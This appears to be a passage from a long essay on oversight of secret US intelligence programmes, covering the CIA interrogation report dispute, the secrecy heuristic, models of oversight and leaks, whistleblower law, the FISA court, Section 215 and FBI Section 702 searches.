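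The CIA also objected that the committee's staff had relied on documents without interviewing participants. A criminal investigation had made interviews difficult, because the agency would not compel employees who might face charges to appear. The committee did use interviews that the inspector general and the CIA's oral history programme had already conducted. New interviews might have changed the explanation of why officers said what they did, but they could hardly have changed the order of events in the records. The CIA's objection that the staff did not understand how it uses intelligence is stronger. Information that confirms an earlier report can still matter if the earlier source was doubtful, though this does not mean the information was unavailable elsewhere.

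Six Republican senators, including the committee's vice chairman, Saxby Chambliss, dissented from the study. *Minority Views*, by Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, recalls that the committee had voted 14 to 1 to begin it. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes the dissenters' charge that the result was politically motivated. They cited John Brennan, who became the CIA's director in 2013 and had told Chambliss that the study was a "prosecutor's brief". The study therefore can't be treated as neutral, but Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture*, a summary by an advocacy group that opposed the programme, notes that both the minority and the CIA acknowledged significant mistakes.

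The most important part of the dispute may be the CIA's admission that it needed to develop the "structure, expertise, and methodologies" to evaluate its covert actions more objectively. Zenko, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes this admission in *The CIA's Torture Report Response* and asks on what basis the agency had been calling the programme a success. He raises the same doubt about its drone strikes, citing officials at the National Counterterrorism Center who told him that CIA analysts were more likely than their own to discount reports of civilian deaths. An agency that never has to prove its results to outsiders can fail to learn them itself, so the usual picture of information asymmetry, in which the agency knows its results and the public does not, may be too generous.

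### Why secret claims sound convincing

Some experimental evidence suggests that people give extra weight to claims they cannot check, so agencies may gain by making them.

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy decisions. In the first, participants recommended which foreign political candidates to support, and they gave secret information more weight than public information. In the second, participants rated documents that appeared to come from the State Department and the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy. They rated a document's quality higher when told it was secret. In the third, participants again rated a National Security Council document more highly when it was presented as secret rather than public.

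*Secret Information Is More Trusted*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes researchers' description of an experiment. Participants read two real policy papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers randomly described one as previously classified and the other as always public. Most people thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever paper it was.

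The random labels matter because the text stayed the same and only the reader's belief about its secrecy changed. Trusting the label is not clearly irrational, since officials may write more frankly when they expect few readers, and spies sometimes learn things that no newspaper could. But a classification marking reflects the harm that release could cause, not the accuracy of the text, and an agency can apply it to its own claims.

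Most participants preferred the secret paper, which shows the direction of the effect, but the effect might be much weaker among people who already distrust the government. Researchers have since studied related questions rather than repeating the experiments. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments with nationally representative samples to argue that statements from unnamed officials can raise support for military action by leading people to infer that it is succeeding. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick held the outcome of a conflict constant and varied whether the government had hidden its involvement from the public, which tests approval of secret operations rather than trust in secret information. For now, the evidence for the secrecy heuristic comes mainly from one team.

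### Waiting for complaints

Legislators could investigate an agency's results themselves, but they have reasons not to. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for a legislature to supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems by reading an agency's documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Legislators then respond to the complaints.

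"Congressional Oversight Overlooked: Police Patrols versus Fire Alarms" argued that Congress sensibly prefers responding to complaints (alarms) over searching for problems itself (patrols), and that critics had mistaken this preference for neglect. Patrols take time, and most of what they examine is harmless. A complaint points to conduct that somebody cares about, and a legislator who fixes it earns a voter's gratitude. Other people also do most of the work of finding the problem.

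Relying on complaints to reveal problems works well for an agency that sets the price of electricity, because customers read their bills. In secret work, the people who would complain mostly don't know that anything has happened to them. Almost every American with a telephone had a stake in the NSA's phone records programme, but almost none could object to it before 2013. Even if some had found out, they would probably have complained about privacy, not about whether the programme worked. A useless programme harms nobody in particular except taxpayers, so it may never prompt a complaint, and outsiders must then depend on insiders and leaks to learn of the failure.

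In Lupia and McCubbins's (1994) *Learning from Oversight*, whether oversight keeps expert officials from misleading legislators depends on what legislators can learn from the people who report to them, and so partly on those people's incentives. Some scholars had assumed that officials would systematically mislead legislators, and others that oversight was enough to prevent it. An official who may lose her job if an auditor disproves her claim has a reason to lower *f* in the earlier calculation, but an official whose claims nobody can check lacks that reason.

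### When watching decisions makes them worse

Overseers who watch everything an agency does can make its results harder to judge. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) modelled an expert who wants to look competent to a principal, and he distinguished between the principal seeing the expert's action and seeing its consequence. An expert who expects to be judged on the action alone has an incentive to ignore private information and do what a competent person would normally be expected to do. This makes the decision worse, and it makes competence harder to judge because good and bad experts end up doing the same thing.

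A simplified example shows how this could affect an intelligence analyst. Suppose that a militant group plans an attack in 30% of the periods an agency studies. Half of the analysts are skilled and always read the evidence correctly, the other half do no better than a coin toss, and no analyst knows which kind he is. An honest analyst who reads the evidence as pointing to an attack will be right about 56% of the time, so his overseer should want to hear the warning.

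But suppose the overseer sees only the report and never learns what the group was planning. If all analysts were honest, skilled ones would warn of an attack 30% of the time and guessers 50% of the time. A warning would therefore lower the overseer's estimate of the chance that the analyst is skilled from 50% to 37.5%, and a reassuring report would raise it to about 58%. An analyst who cares about his career has a reason to write the reassuring report whatever he sees. Once everyone does that, the reports carry no information.

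Now suppose the overseer later learns the truth. A correct report raises the estimate of the analyst's skill to two-thirds, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. An analyst who sees signs of an attack can expect an average estimate of 37.5% if he reports them and only 29% if he doesn't, so he does better by reporting honestly. This fits a further result in the working-paper version of *The wrong kind of transparency* (Prat, 2002), that the two kinds of transparency complement each other, so seeing actions does less harm when the principal also sees their consequences.

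Prat's argument favours reviewing a secret agency's predictions and operations after their results are known over supervising each decision as officers make it. But the results of secret agencies are especially hard to see. The argument is also about competence, so it gives no reason to hide an agency's actions from an overseer checking whether they are legal, since a wiretap that finds a spy can still be illegal.

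### What an audit of files can settle

Auditors with clearance can test an agency's claims by reading a sample of its files. Suppose, as before, that an agency claims success for 90% of its useless programmes. If auditors expose four in five of these false claims and never reject a true one, only 18% of useless programmes will still have a claim of success. A claim that survives the audit then raises belief that the programme works from 0.5 to 0.85, compared with 0.53 without an audit.

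To learn how well an agency usually does, auditors need a sample drawn from all of its operations. The agencies themselves had put forward the 12 phone records cases and the 20 interrogation cases. Finding little value in an agency's best examples is strong evidence against a programme. But if the auditors had found 12 real successes, they would still not have known how many thousands of searches had led nowhere. Auditors also depend on records that officials may not have kept. The CIA destroyed videotapes of interrogations in 2005, and it kept few formal records of detainees at the secret prison that held more than half of them.

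Even someone with complete files cannot know for certain what would have happened without a programme. But the files can show who already had a piece of information and when, which was enough to refute many of the claims about phone records and interrogation. An agency could make its results easier to judge by recording, before it uses an intrusive method, what it already knows and which other methods it has tried. The two dissenters on the phone records programme made similar proposals. Brand called for regular formal reassessments, and Cook recommended that the agencies develop measures for comparing programmes.

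Files can also help outsiders judge whether an agency has prevented rare catastrophes, since counting the years without one reveals so little. An agency that stopped a serious attack should hold evidence such as seized weapons, intercepted plans or statements from the people involved, and an auditor can ask to see it. Deterrence is harder to audit because an enemy who decides not to attack leaves nothing in the agency's files.

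Finally, the public has to take the auditor's word for what the files contain. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board made its word easier to trust by publishing its reasoning on individual cases alongside the dissents, which showed that its members disagreed about how to value the results, not about the cases themselves. The Senate committee published its findings and a long summary, but the full study of more than 6,700 pages stayed classified. When the committee and the CIA disagreed about a case, readers could not check most of the documents that both sides cited.

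## How secret programmes come to light

Auditors can only request files on programmes they know exist. Most known abuses by American secret agencies stayed hidden until someone outside official channels revealed them. The four best-known exposures began with a burglary, two newspaper investigations and a contractor who copied secret files.

### Four exposures

On the night of 8 March 1971, eight antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents, according to WHYY's *How to break into the FBI*. They suspected that the bureau was spying on dissenters, and the files proved it. One memo recommended more interviews with activists to "enhance the paranoia" among them. The burglars mailed copies to newspapers and to two members of Congress, who gave theirs to the FBI. WHYY's *After exposing FBI’s agenda against left in ’71, burglars leave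 the shadows* reports that *The New York Times* and others also returned the papers, but *The Washington Post* printed them.

One page stolen from the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, contained the unexplained word COINTELPRO, the name of an FBI programme for covertly disrupting political groups. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, formally ended the programme in April 1971. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for documents explaining the word and got the first of them in December 1973. The full story came out only through the Church Committee, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Activists Raid FBI Office in Media, PA*. The FBI never caught the burglars, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), and most of them revealed their names only in 2014.

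Congress publicly investigated the CIA's domestic spying only after a newspaper reported it. On 22 December 1974, Seymour Hersh wrote in *The New York Times* that the CIA had run a large illegal operation against antiwar activists and other dissidents inside the United States, and held files on at least 10,000 Americans. In 1973 the CIA's director had ordered staff to compile a list of possible abuses. His successor, William Colby, had described the list to the senior members of Congress who supervised the agency, but none of them opened a public inquiry. Within six weeks of Hersh's article, President Gerald Ford had appointed a commission and the Senate had created the Church Committee. The committee also investigated programmes that Hersh had not reported, including SHAMROCK, in which telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams.

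James Risen and Eric Lichtblau revealed Stellar Wind's warrantless interceptions in *The New York Times* on 16 December 2005. The paper had held the story for more than a year at the White House's request. One of its sources, Thomas Tamm, was a lawyer in James Baker's office at the Justice Department. He had no access to the programme but had heard colleagues mention it and suspected that it was illegal. Bush acknowledged the interceptions the day after the article appeared. In 2008 Congress authorised a version of them, protected the telephone companies from lawsuits, and ordered the inspectors general's review that later made much about Stellar Wind public. Prosecutors charged nobody over the surveillance itself.

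In June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order, leaked by Snowden, that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls. *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* then described PRISM, through which the NSA collected foreigners' communications from internet companies. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records, and in June Congress voted to end it. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. The surveillance court and the congressional intelligence committees had known about the phone records collection for years. Two senators, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, had warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but they could not legally disclose the interpretation.

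| Programme | Began | Came to light | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 30 |
| CIA's secret opening of letters between Americans and the Soviet Union | 1953 | 1974 | 21 |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | 15 |
| Stellar Wind | 2001 | 2005 | 4 |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2013 | 12 |

These dates depend on what counts as coming to light. COINTELPRO's name became public in 1971, but most of its methods did not. The NSA's collection of phone records began as part of Stellar Wind and moved under court orders in 2006. That May, *USA Today* reported that the agency was building a huge database of domestic calls. Telephone companies disputed the story, and the government did not confirm the collection until 2013, after Snowden leaked a document that nobody could deny.

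### How long a secret lasts

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Grimes tried to calculate how quickly secrets come out. He wanted to show that vast supposed conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have collapsed long ago. Suppose that *N* people know a secret and that each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. As with reviewers noticing a violation, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treated φ as a steady yearly rate of leaks, which makes the probability of exposure within *t* years

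*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

He estimated *p* from three scandals:

| Case | People counted | Years hidden | Estimated *p*, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

To get these figures, Grimes assumed that each secret had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. He then used the lowest estimate, about four in a million per person per year, as the best case for keeping a secret.

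With 30,000 insiders, φ is about 0.1155, so φ*t* over six years is 0.693 and *L*, the chance of exposure, is 50%. Grimes assumed this 50% when estimating *p*, so it is not a finding of the model. With 30 insiders, φ is about 0.00012, and the chance of exposure is 0.07% over six years and about 0.4% over 30 years. With the estimate of *p* from the FBI case, 30 insiders would have a 4.3% chance of exposure in six years, nearly 60 times higher.

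Grimes also calculated how many people could share a secret while keeping the chance of exposure below 5%. The limit was 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century. He concluded that lasting secrets probably depend more on few people knowing them than on those people being unusually discreet. If so, a programme that machines could run with few staff might stay secret for longer.

The paper contained a mathematical mistake. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment posted three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that the formula failed when the number of insiders changed over time. It implied that the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as insiders died, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the rate over the whole period, replacing φ*t* with the integral of φ from 0 to *t*. The results for a constant number of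 insiders did not change. Because φ cannot exceed 1, the formula still never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even if millions of people know the secret, but this hardly matters for small programmes.

### The secrets nobody has found

A more serious problem is that all three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, draws on David Coady's observation that nobody can list the secrets that are still safe. Without knowing how many there are, we cannot know what fraction of secrets come out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares Grimes to someone who judges all toupees by the ones he notices, which are the bad ones.

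If there had been 100 programmes of PRISM's size and only one had been exposed within six years, the chance of exposure in that time would be about 1%, not 50%. The value of *p* would then be less than one-seventieth of Grimes's estimate.

Grimes admitted that using exposed cases might bias *p* upwards, but argued that his other choices pushed it down. He had counted the NSA's entire staff as insiders, when far fewer people knew about PRISM. If only 300 people had known, *p* would be 100 times higher. Hagen argues that an agency's size is a poor guide to how many people could expose a particular programme. The errors he and Grimes describe bias *p* in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is.

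The three cases also differ greatly. Doctors published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret from their profession. Hagen reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators. Hagen thinks this goes too far, because all three worked for or inside the institutions concerned. But a model based only on leaks by insiders cannot explain the Media burglary.

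Stellar Wind, a programme Grimes did not use, offers a rough test of his estimates. If 500 people had access for just over four years, his lowest estimate gives less than a 1% chance of exposure and his highest gives about 38%. The higher estimate fits better, but Stellar Wind can serve as a test only because it was exposed. The earlier calculation about adding reviewers to a compartment assumed a leak rate of one in 1,000 per person per year, about four times Grimes's highest estimate and 240 times his lowest. If the true rate is closer to either of his estimates, admitting ten more lawyers would be even less risky than that calculation suggested.

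Grimes's model also assumes that one leak is enough to end a secret, but the 2006 *USA Today* article shows that it may not be. Hagen similarly argues that people who claim to have taken part in famous plots may convince few others without proof.

Relying on known cases also biases comparisons of the five programmes' dates. The two programmes from 2001 came out sooner than the older ones, but this does not show that secrets now last for less time, because a programme that began in 2001 and will stay hidden for 30 years cannot appear in a list made in 2026. The evidence does support the more modest conclusion that a secret is more likely to come out if more people know it and more time passes. Ross accepts in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that this kind of argument may count against large conspiracies, but shows that it cannot rule out small ones that never need new members.

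### Why governments tolerate leaks

If leaks are the main way that secrets come out, it matters whether governments could stop them. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013) found that the American government had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the media in the 96 years since Congress passed the Espionage Act. Eight of those cases came under President Obama. Prosecutions are usually said to be rare because leakers are hard to catch and a trial might reveal more secrets. Pozen thinks this is only part of the reason, since agencies reported few leaks to the Justice Department, which rarely used its strongest tool, subpoenas to journalists.

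Pozen's explanation is that senior officials benefit from a leaky system. He distinguishes plants, which the leadership has authorised, from true leaks, which it has not. Between them are what he calls "pleaks", which have some degree of approval that nobody spells out. Unnamed officials described the CIA's secret drone strikes to reporters, for example, so the government could defend the strikes without formally admitting to them. Leaks can also reassure Congress and the press that they are not completely uninformed. He argues that officials have to leave many true leaks unpunished for plants to remain useful. If prosecutors pursued every true leak, readers would know that any unpunished story was a plant.

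The political theorist Rahul Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, accepts much of the account of pleaks but doubts that officials tolerate true leaks by choice. Experienced observers can often guess who planted a story by asking whose interests it serves, so leaving true leaks unpunished provides little cover for planted ones. He also questions why officials would tolerate disclosures as damaging to them as those about the NSA, and argues that they have limited power to stop them. If prosecutors routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers would go to foreign publishers, which is the reason Snowden gave for choosing *The Guardian*. Lie detectors are unreliable, and a crackdown provokes the press and civil liberties groups.

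Both explanations are probably partly true. The Justice Department dropped some of its limits on subpoenas to journalists in April 2025, which suggests that its earlier restraint was at least partly a choice. But Pozen's argument gives little reason to expect the worst secrets to leak. Officials gain from disclosures that make them look effective or trustworthy, and they have no such reason to welcome a story about a programme that is both illegal and embarrassing, so a government can leak constantly and still keep such programmes secret.

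### Leakers as a check

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar asks who can ensure that officials use secrecy only for proper ends. This is difficult, as the Claremont Review of Books summarises, because spotting an abuse of secrecy requires access to the secrets. According to a review published by the CIA, Sagar considers whistleblowers, anonymous leakers and the press the most effective check on the executive because they push Congress and the courts into action. All four exposures fit this view.

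But Sagar doesn't think leaks are a safe check just because they are effective. A leaker usually sees only part of a programme and decides alone what the public should know. If the leaker stays anonymous, readers cannot judge his motives, and other officials may be unable to correct him without revealing more. In *Creaky Leviathan*, Sagar adds that outsiders cannot add up the harm leaks do, because governments often have good reason to hide it. He therefore proposes judging each disclosure separately, with praise for those that reveal serious wrongdoing and possible punishment for the rest.

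Snowden's case shows how hard Sagar's rule is to apply. He revealed a phone-records programme that a court later found unlawful, but he also gave journalists a great deal of material about spying on foreign governments, much of which was probably legal. Under the rule, he deserves both praise and criticism. Waiting for a more careful source would also have been risky, because one might never have appeared.

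### Whistleblowers with clearances in 2026

Employees can also report wrongdoing legally, without going to the press. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can pass it to the congressional intelligence committees through the head of the agency. Despite its name, the act created a process for complaints but no specific protection against retaliation (Congressional Research Service, 2019). President Obama introduced the first specific protections by directive in 2012. Congress put similar rules into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018, five years after Snowden, a contractor, went to the press.

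These rules forbid agencies to sack or demote staff, or revoke their clearances, for making a lawful report. Clearances matter because an intelligence officer who loses one usually loses the job as well. A person who suffers retaliation first complains within the agency and can then request an external review by the intelligence community's inspector general, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Under the U.S. Code's section on the *Inspector General external review panel*, a panel has 270 days to decide the case. If it finds that the agency retaliated, it can only recommend that the agency head take corrective action.

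The U.S. Code also excludes certain dismissals from its whistleblower protections, including some that an agency head orders in the national interest and reports to Congress. Most federal employees can take a retaliation case to an independent board and then to court, but intelligence staff cannot. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) reports that two statutes protecting whistleblowers at other federal contractors do not apply to the intelligence agencies. It also describes a new executive order that requires contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work for the executive branch. The order does not mention employees, but a committee that receives a tip from one may well send a request that the contractor must then report.

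None of these protections covers a disclosure of classified information to the press. The American Constitution Society (2017) notes that prosecutors have mostly charged leakers under the Espionage Act, and courts have not let defendants argue that the public benefited from the disclosure. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*, the classification order gives no weight to informed public debate, so officials do not have to consider that benefit when they classify a document.

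Still, the official channel can work. In August 2019 a CIA officer complained that President Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, withheld it from Congress. The inspector general then told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without saying what was in it. Now that they knew about it, the committees demanded the complaint. Newspapers reported the dispute, and the administration released the text in September. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

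Staff can take a complaint about a secret programme to an inspector general only if the inspector general is cleared to hear it. The NSA's inspector general had no access to Stellar Wind for its first ten months, so an engineer with doubts could not lawfully have described the programme to him.

Employees also need to know that they have a right to complain. In August 2026 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency's nondisclosure agreements lacked provisions on whistleblowers' rights (Wagner 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). The Trump administration was then considering a standard agreement for the whole government. In September, Democrats from Virginia introduced a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if an agency punished them for breaking a nondisclosure agreement (Wagner 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue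 if disciplined over violating NDAs*). In July the House intelligence committee had approved a bill that would give the intelligence community's inspector general more law enforcement authority (ExecutiveGov 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*).

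## American intelligence oversight since 1976

Leaks are an unreliable way to supervise a secret agency because they usually depend on someone willing to break the law, but Congress had few other means before the mid-1970s. A few senior members of its armed services and appropriations committees dealt with the CIA in private, and one of them, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, said in 1956 that there were things about the agency he would rather not know. After the Church Committee reported in 1976, Congress created permanent oversight bodies with cleared staff and legal powers. These bodies have found many violations that no leak exposed, but they did not stop the bulk collection of phone records before Snowden revealed it.

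### The committees and the duty to notify

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, and the House created its own committee the next year. A 1980 law requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including important planned operations. The committees question officials in closed hearings, send cleared staff to read files, and write the annual bill that authorises intelligence spending. They can also ask Congress to forbid an operation. In 1984, for example, Congress barred the CIA from supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

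Since 1974 the president has had to approve each covert CIA operation personally, in a document called a finding, and report it to Congress. The intelligence committees cannot veto it. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee.

President Ronald Reagan's staff got around both the spending ban and the duty to notify Congress. They kept supplying the Contras, partly with profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Reagan approved those sales in a January 1986 finding that told the CIA's director not to inform Congress, and the committees learned of them ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. In 1991 Congress required presidents to put findings in writing and banned retroactive approval. But the law still requires only "timely" notice, and a president who delays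 it faces no legal penalty.

Legislators can also be notified of a programme without being able to act on what they learn. After a briefing on Stellar Wind in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could not evaluate the programme because secrecy rules prevented him from consulting staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy as proof that he had objected. The Senate has a procedure for publishing a secret over the president's objection, but it has never published one that way.

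### The surveillance court

Congress created the surveillance court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts, and they usually hear only the government's side. To tap an American's phone, the government must show probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power. Most targets never learn of the surveillance. If the government uses the evidence to prosecute someone, it must tell that person, but courts have refused to show defence lawyers the surveillance application.

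The court's approval rate made critics call it a rubber stamp. *The Wall Street Journal* counted 11 rejections among more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, or about one in 3,000. The presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered in October 2013 that this figure ignored applications that the government had changed under pressure from the court. His staff had tracked three months of cases, and 24.4% of the applications had undergone substantive changes. Later reports by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which counted modifications for whole years, gave similar results:

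| Year | Applications | Granted unchanged | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 (79%) | 339 (19%) | 26 | 9 |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 (71%) | 391 (24%) | 50 | 26 |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 (75%) | 261 (20%) | 42 | 30 |

So the judges do more than sign off on applications. But an approval rate cannot show whether the court is lenient or the government is careful, and judges also reject very few of the wiretap applications that police make in ordinary criminal cases. Whether the intelligence applications are true matters more, and a judge who hears only the government's side has little means of finding out.

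In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general checked whether FBI agents were keeping the required file of documents to support every factual statement in their applications to monitor Americans. His auditors asked for the files behind 29 applications. The FBI couldn't find four of them, and in three of those cases did not know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average and about 65 in the worst. The auditors did not assess whether the errors were material. A later count put the total at 209 errors, four of which the department considered material.

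That suggests carelessness more than deceit, but the agents, their supervisors and the court had all missed the errors. The audit followed an inquiry into the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications to surveil him, and the inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to hide Page's past relationship with the CIA and later pleaded guilty.

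In 2015 Congress created a panel of cleared outsiders who can argue against the government before the court. A 2024 law requires the court to hear from one of them in its yearly review of the Section 702 programme, unless it finds a reason not to. According to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the outsiders' objections led the government to limit how it shares information about Americans when it vets foreign travellers. The court also sometimes rejects government plans outright. In February 2025 it rejected a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, then approved a new version in April, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

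### Inspectors general and the oversight board

Inspectors general can read an agency's files without waiting for its leaders to volunteer them. Congress began putting these officials in federal departments in 1978 but left the CIA to run its own inspector general's office. After the Iran-Contra affair, it gave the CIA an inspector general nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The CIA's director can stop an investigation by the inspector general to protect national security but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees. Inspectors general can refer crimes to prosecutors, but they cannot punish anyone or order an agency to change. They may also wait months for access to a compartment, as happened with Stellar Wind.

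The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board came out of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. It has five members, no more than three from one party. It can only advise, so its influence comes mostly from publishing what it finds. Its access to classified files let it check the government's claims about the bulk collection of phone records. In 2014 a majority of the board called the collection illegal and urged the government to end it, which Congress did the following year.

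A president who doesn't want the advice of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can leave its seats empty. Congress made the board independent in 2007, but it had no confirmed members until 2012, and it lacked a quorum for much of 2017 and 2018.

### The secret reading of Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records. After a 2006 amendment, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". A reader would have taken this to mean the records of a suspect or of people connected to one.

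The government instead argued to the court that all the phone records were relevant because analysts needed them all to find terrorists' calls hidden among everyone else's. In May 2006 a judge signed an order on that basis. Neither he nor the judges who renewed it about every 90 days wrote an opinion explaining why the statute allowed it. The first such opinion dates from August 2013, more than seven years after the first order and nearly three months after Snowden's leak.

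The government's reading that all phone records were relevant was secret law, a binding legal interpretation that the people it affects cannot read. Secrecy let this doubtful reading go untested, since no outside lawyer could point out that the same reasoning might make all bank records relevant too. When a federal appeals court finally considered the question in 2015, it rejected the government's reading.

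The court's control of the programme was also weak. In early 2009 the Justice Department told the judges that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. Walton wrote that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He did not end the programme, but for about six months he made the NSA ask the court's permission for nearly every search. He could do this only because the government had reported the problem itself.

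Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The Justice Department had prepared a classified paper on the bulk collection, which members could read in a secure room, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House, including dozens of newly elected members. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was false but could not legally say so. After the leak, Clapper apologised for the answer and kept his job until the administration ended in 2017.

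Defenders of secret interpretations say that publishing one can reveal the method. They have a point about Section 215, since anyone who read that "relevant" covered every phone record would have guessed what the NSA was doing. Wyden accepts that operations may be secret but argues that the rules governing them should be public. In this case the rule was hard to separate from the operation, so the choice was between losing some operational secrecy and letting a few officials and judges decide alone what a public statute meant.

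Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice found in 2016 that at least 74 national security opinions and memos written by the Office of Legal Counsel between 2002 and 2009 were still classified. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the government to publish significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, redacted where necessary, and the government has released dozens.

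### The CIA searches its overseers' computers

The Senate committee's study of CIA interrogation, begun in 2009, led to a direct conflict between the committee and the agency. The CIA insisted that committee staff read its files in a building it had leased, on a computer network it had set up. It agreed to give the staff their own section of the network, which CIA employees would enter only to maintain it.

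In 2010 the CIA removed hundreds of documents that the committee's staff had been able to read, and it apologised. Later that year the staff found a set of internal summaries prepared for the agency's director, Leon Panetta. According to the committee's chairman, Senator Dianne Feinstein, the CIA acknowledged significant wrongdoing in these summaries. They became important in 2013, when the CIA disputed many of the committee's findings in its official reply. The staff took a printed portion of the summaries to the Senate for safekeeping.

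The CIA suspected that the committee's staff had obtained the summaries improperly. In January 2014, its director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that CIA employees had searched the committee's section of the network. The agency's acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting her staff. He had been a lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and Feinstein said the study named him more than 1,600 times. In March, she described the search in a speech on the Senate floor. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked Senate computers and predicted that the facts would prove its accusers wrong.

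In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees, two lawyers and three computer specialists, had improperly gained access to the Senate Intelligence Committee's files. Someone had also read some of the committee staff's emails. The inspector general found no factual basis for the accusation against the staff, and said the three specialists had shown "a lack of candor" with his investigators. The CIA's director, John Brennan, apologised to the committee's leaders and appointed a review board to consider whether to discipline the five. In January 2015 the board blamed ambiguous rules about the shared network and recommended against it. The Justice Department had already declined to prosecute either side.

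The inspector general did his job well, and the committee published its summary in December 2014 despite the dispute. The overseers learned what had happened and an investigator with a security clearance judged it wrong, but nobody faced any consequences. If the CIA's director had not told Feinstein about the search, her staff might never have noticed it, because the network belonged to the CIA.

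### FBI searches for Americans

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants. It had nearly 350,000 targets a year by 2026, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The FISA court approves the rules once a year rather than each target. When a target writes to an American, the government keeps the message too, and analysts can later search the collection for the American's name or email address. The FBI can search only the part that concerns its own national security investigations, which covered about 3% of targets in 2025.

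FBI staff misused these searches on a large scale. They looked for information about people involved in the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of January 2021, and about political figures, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Official counts, which The Record gives for 2021 and PCLOB for later years, show how far the numbers have fallen since:

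| Year | FBI search terms for Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
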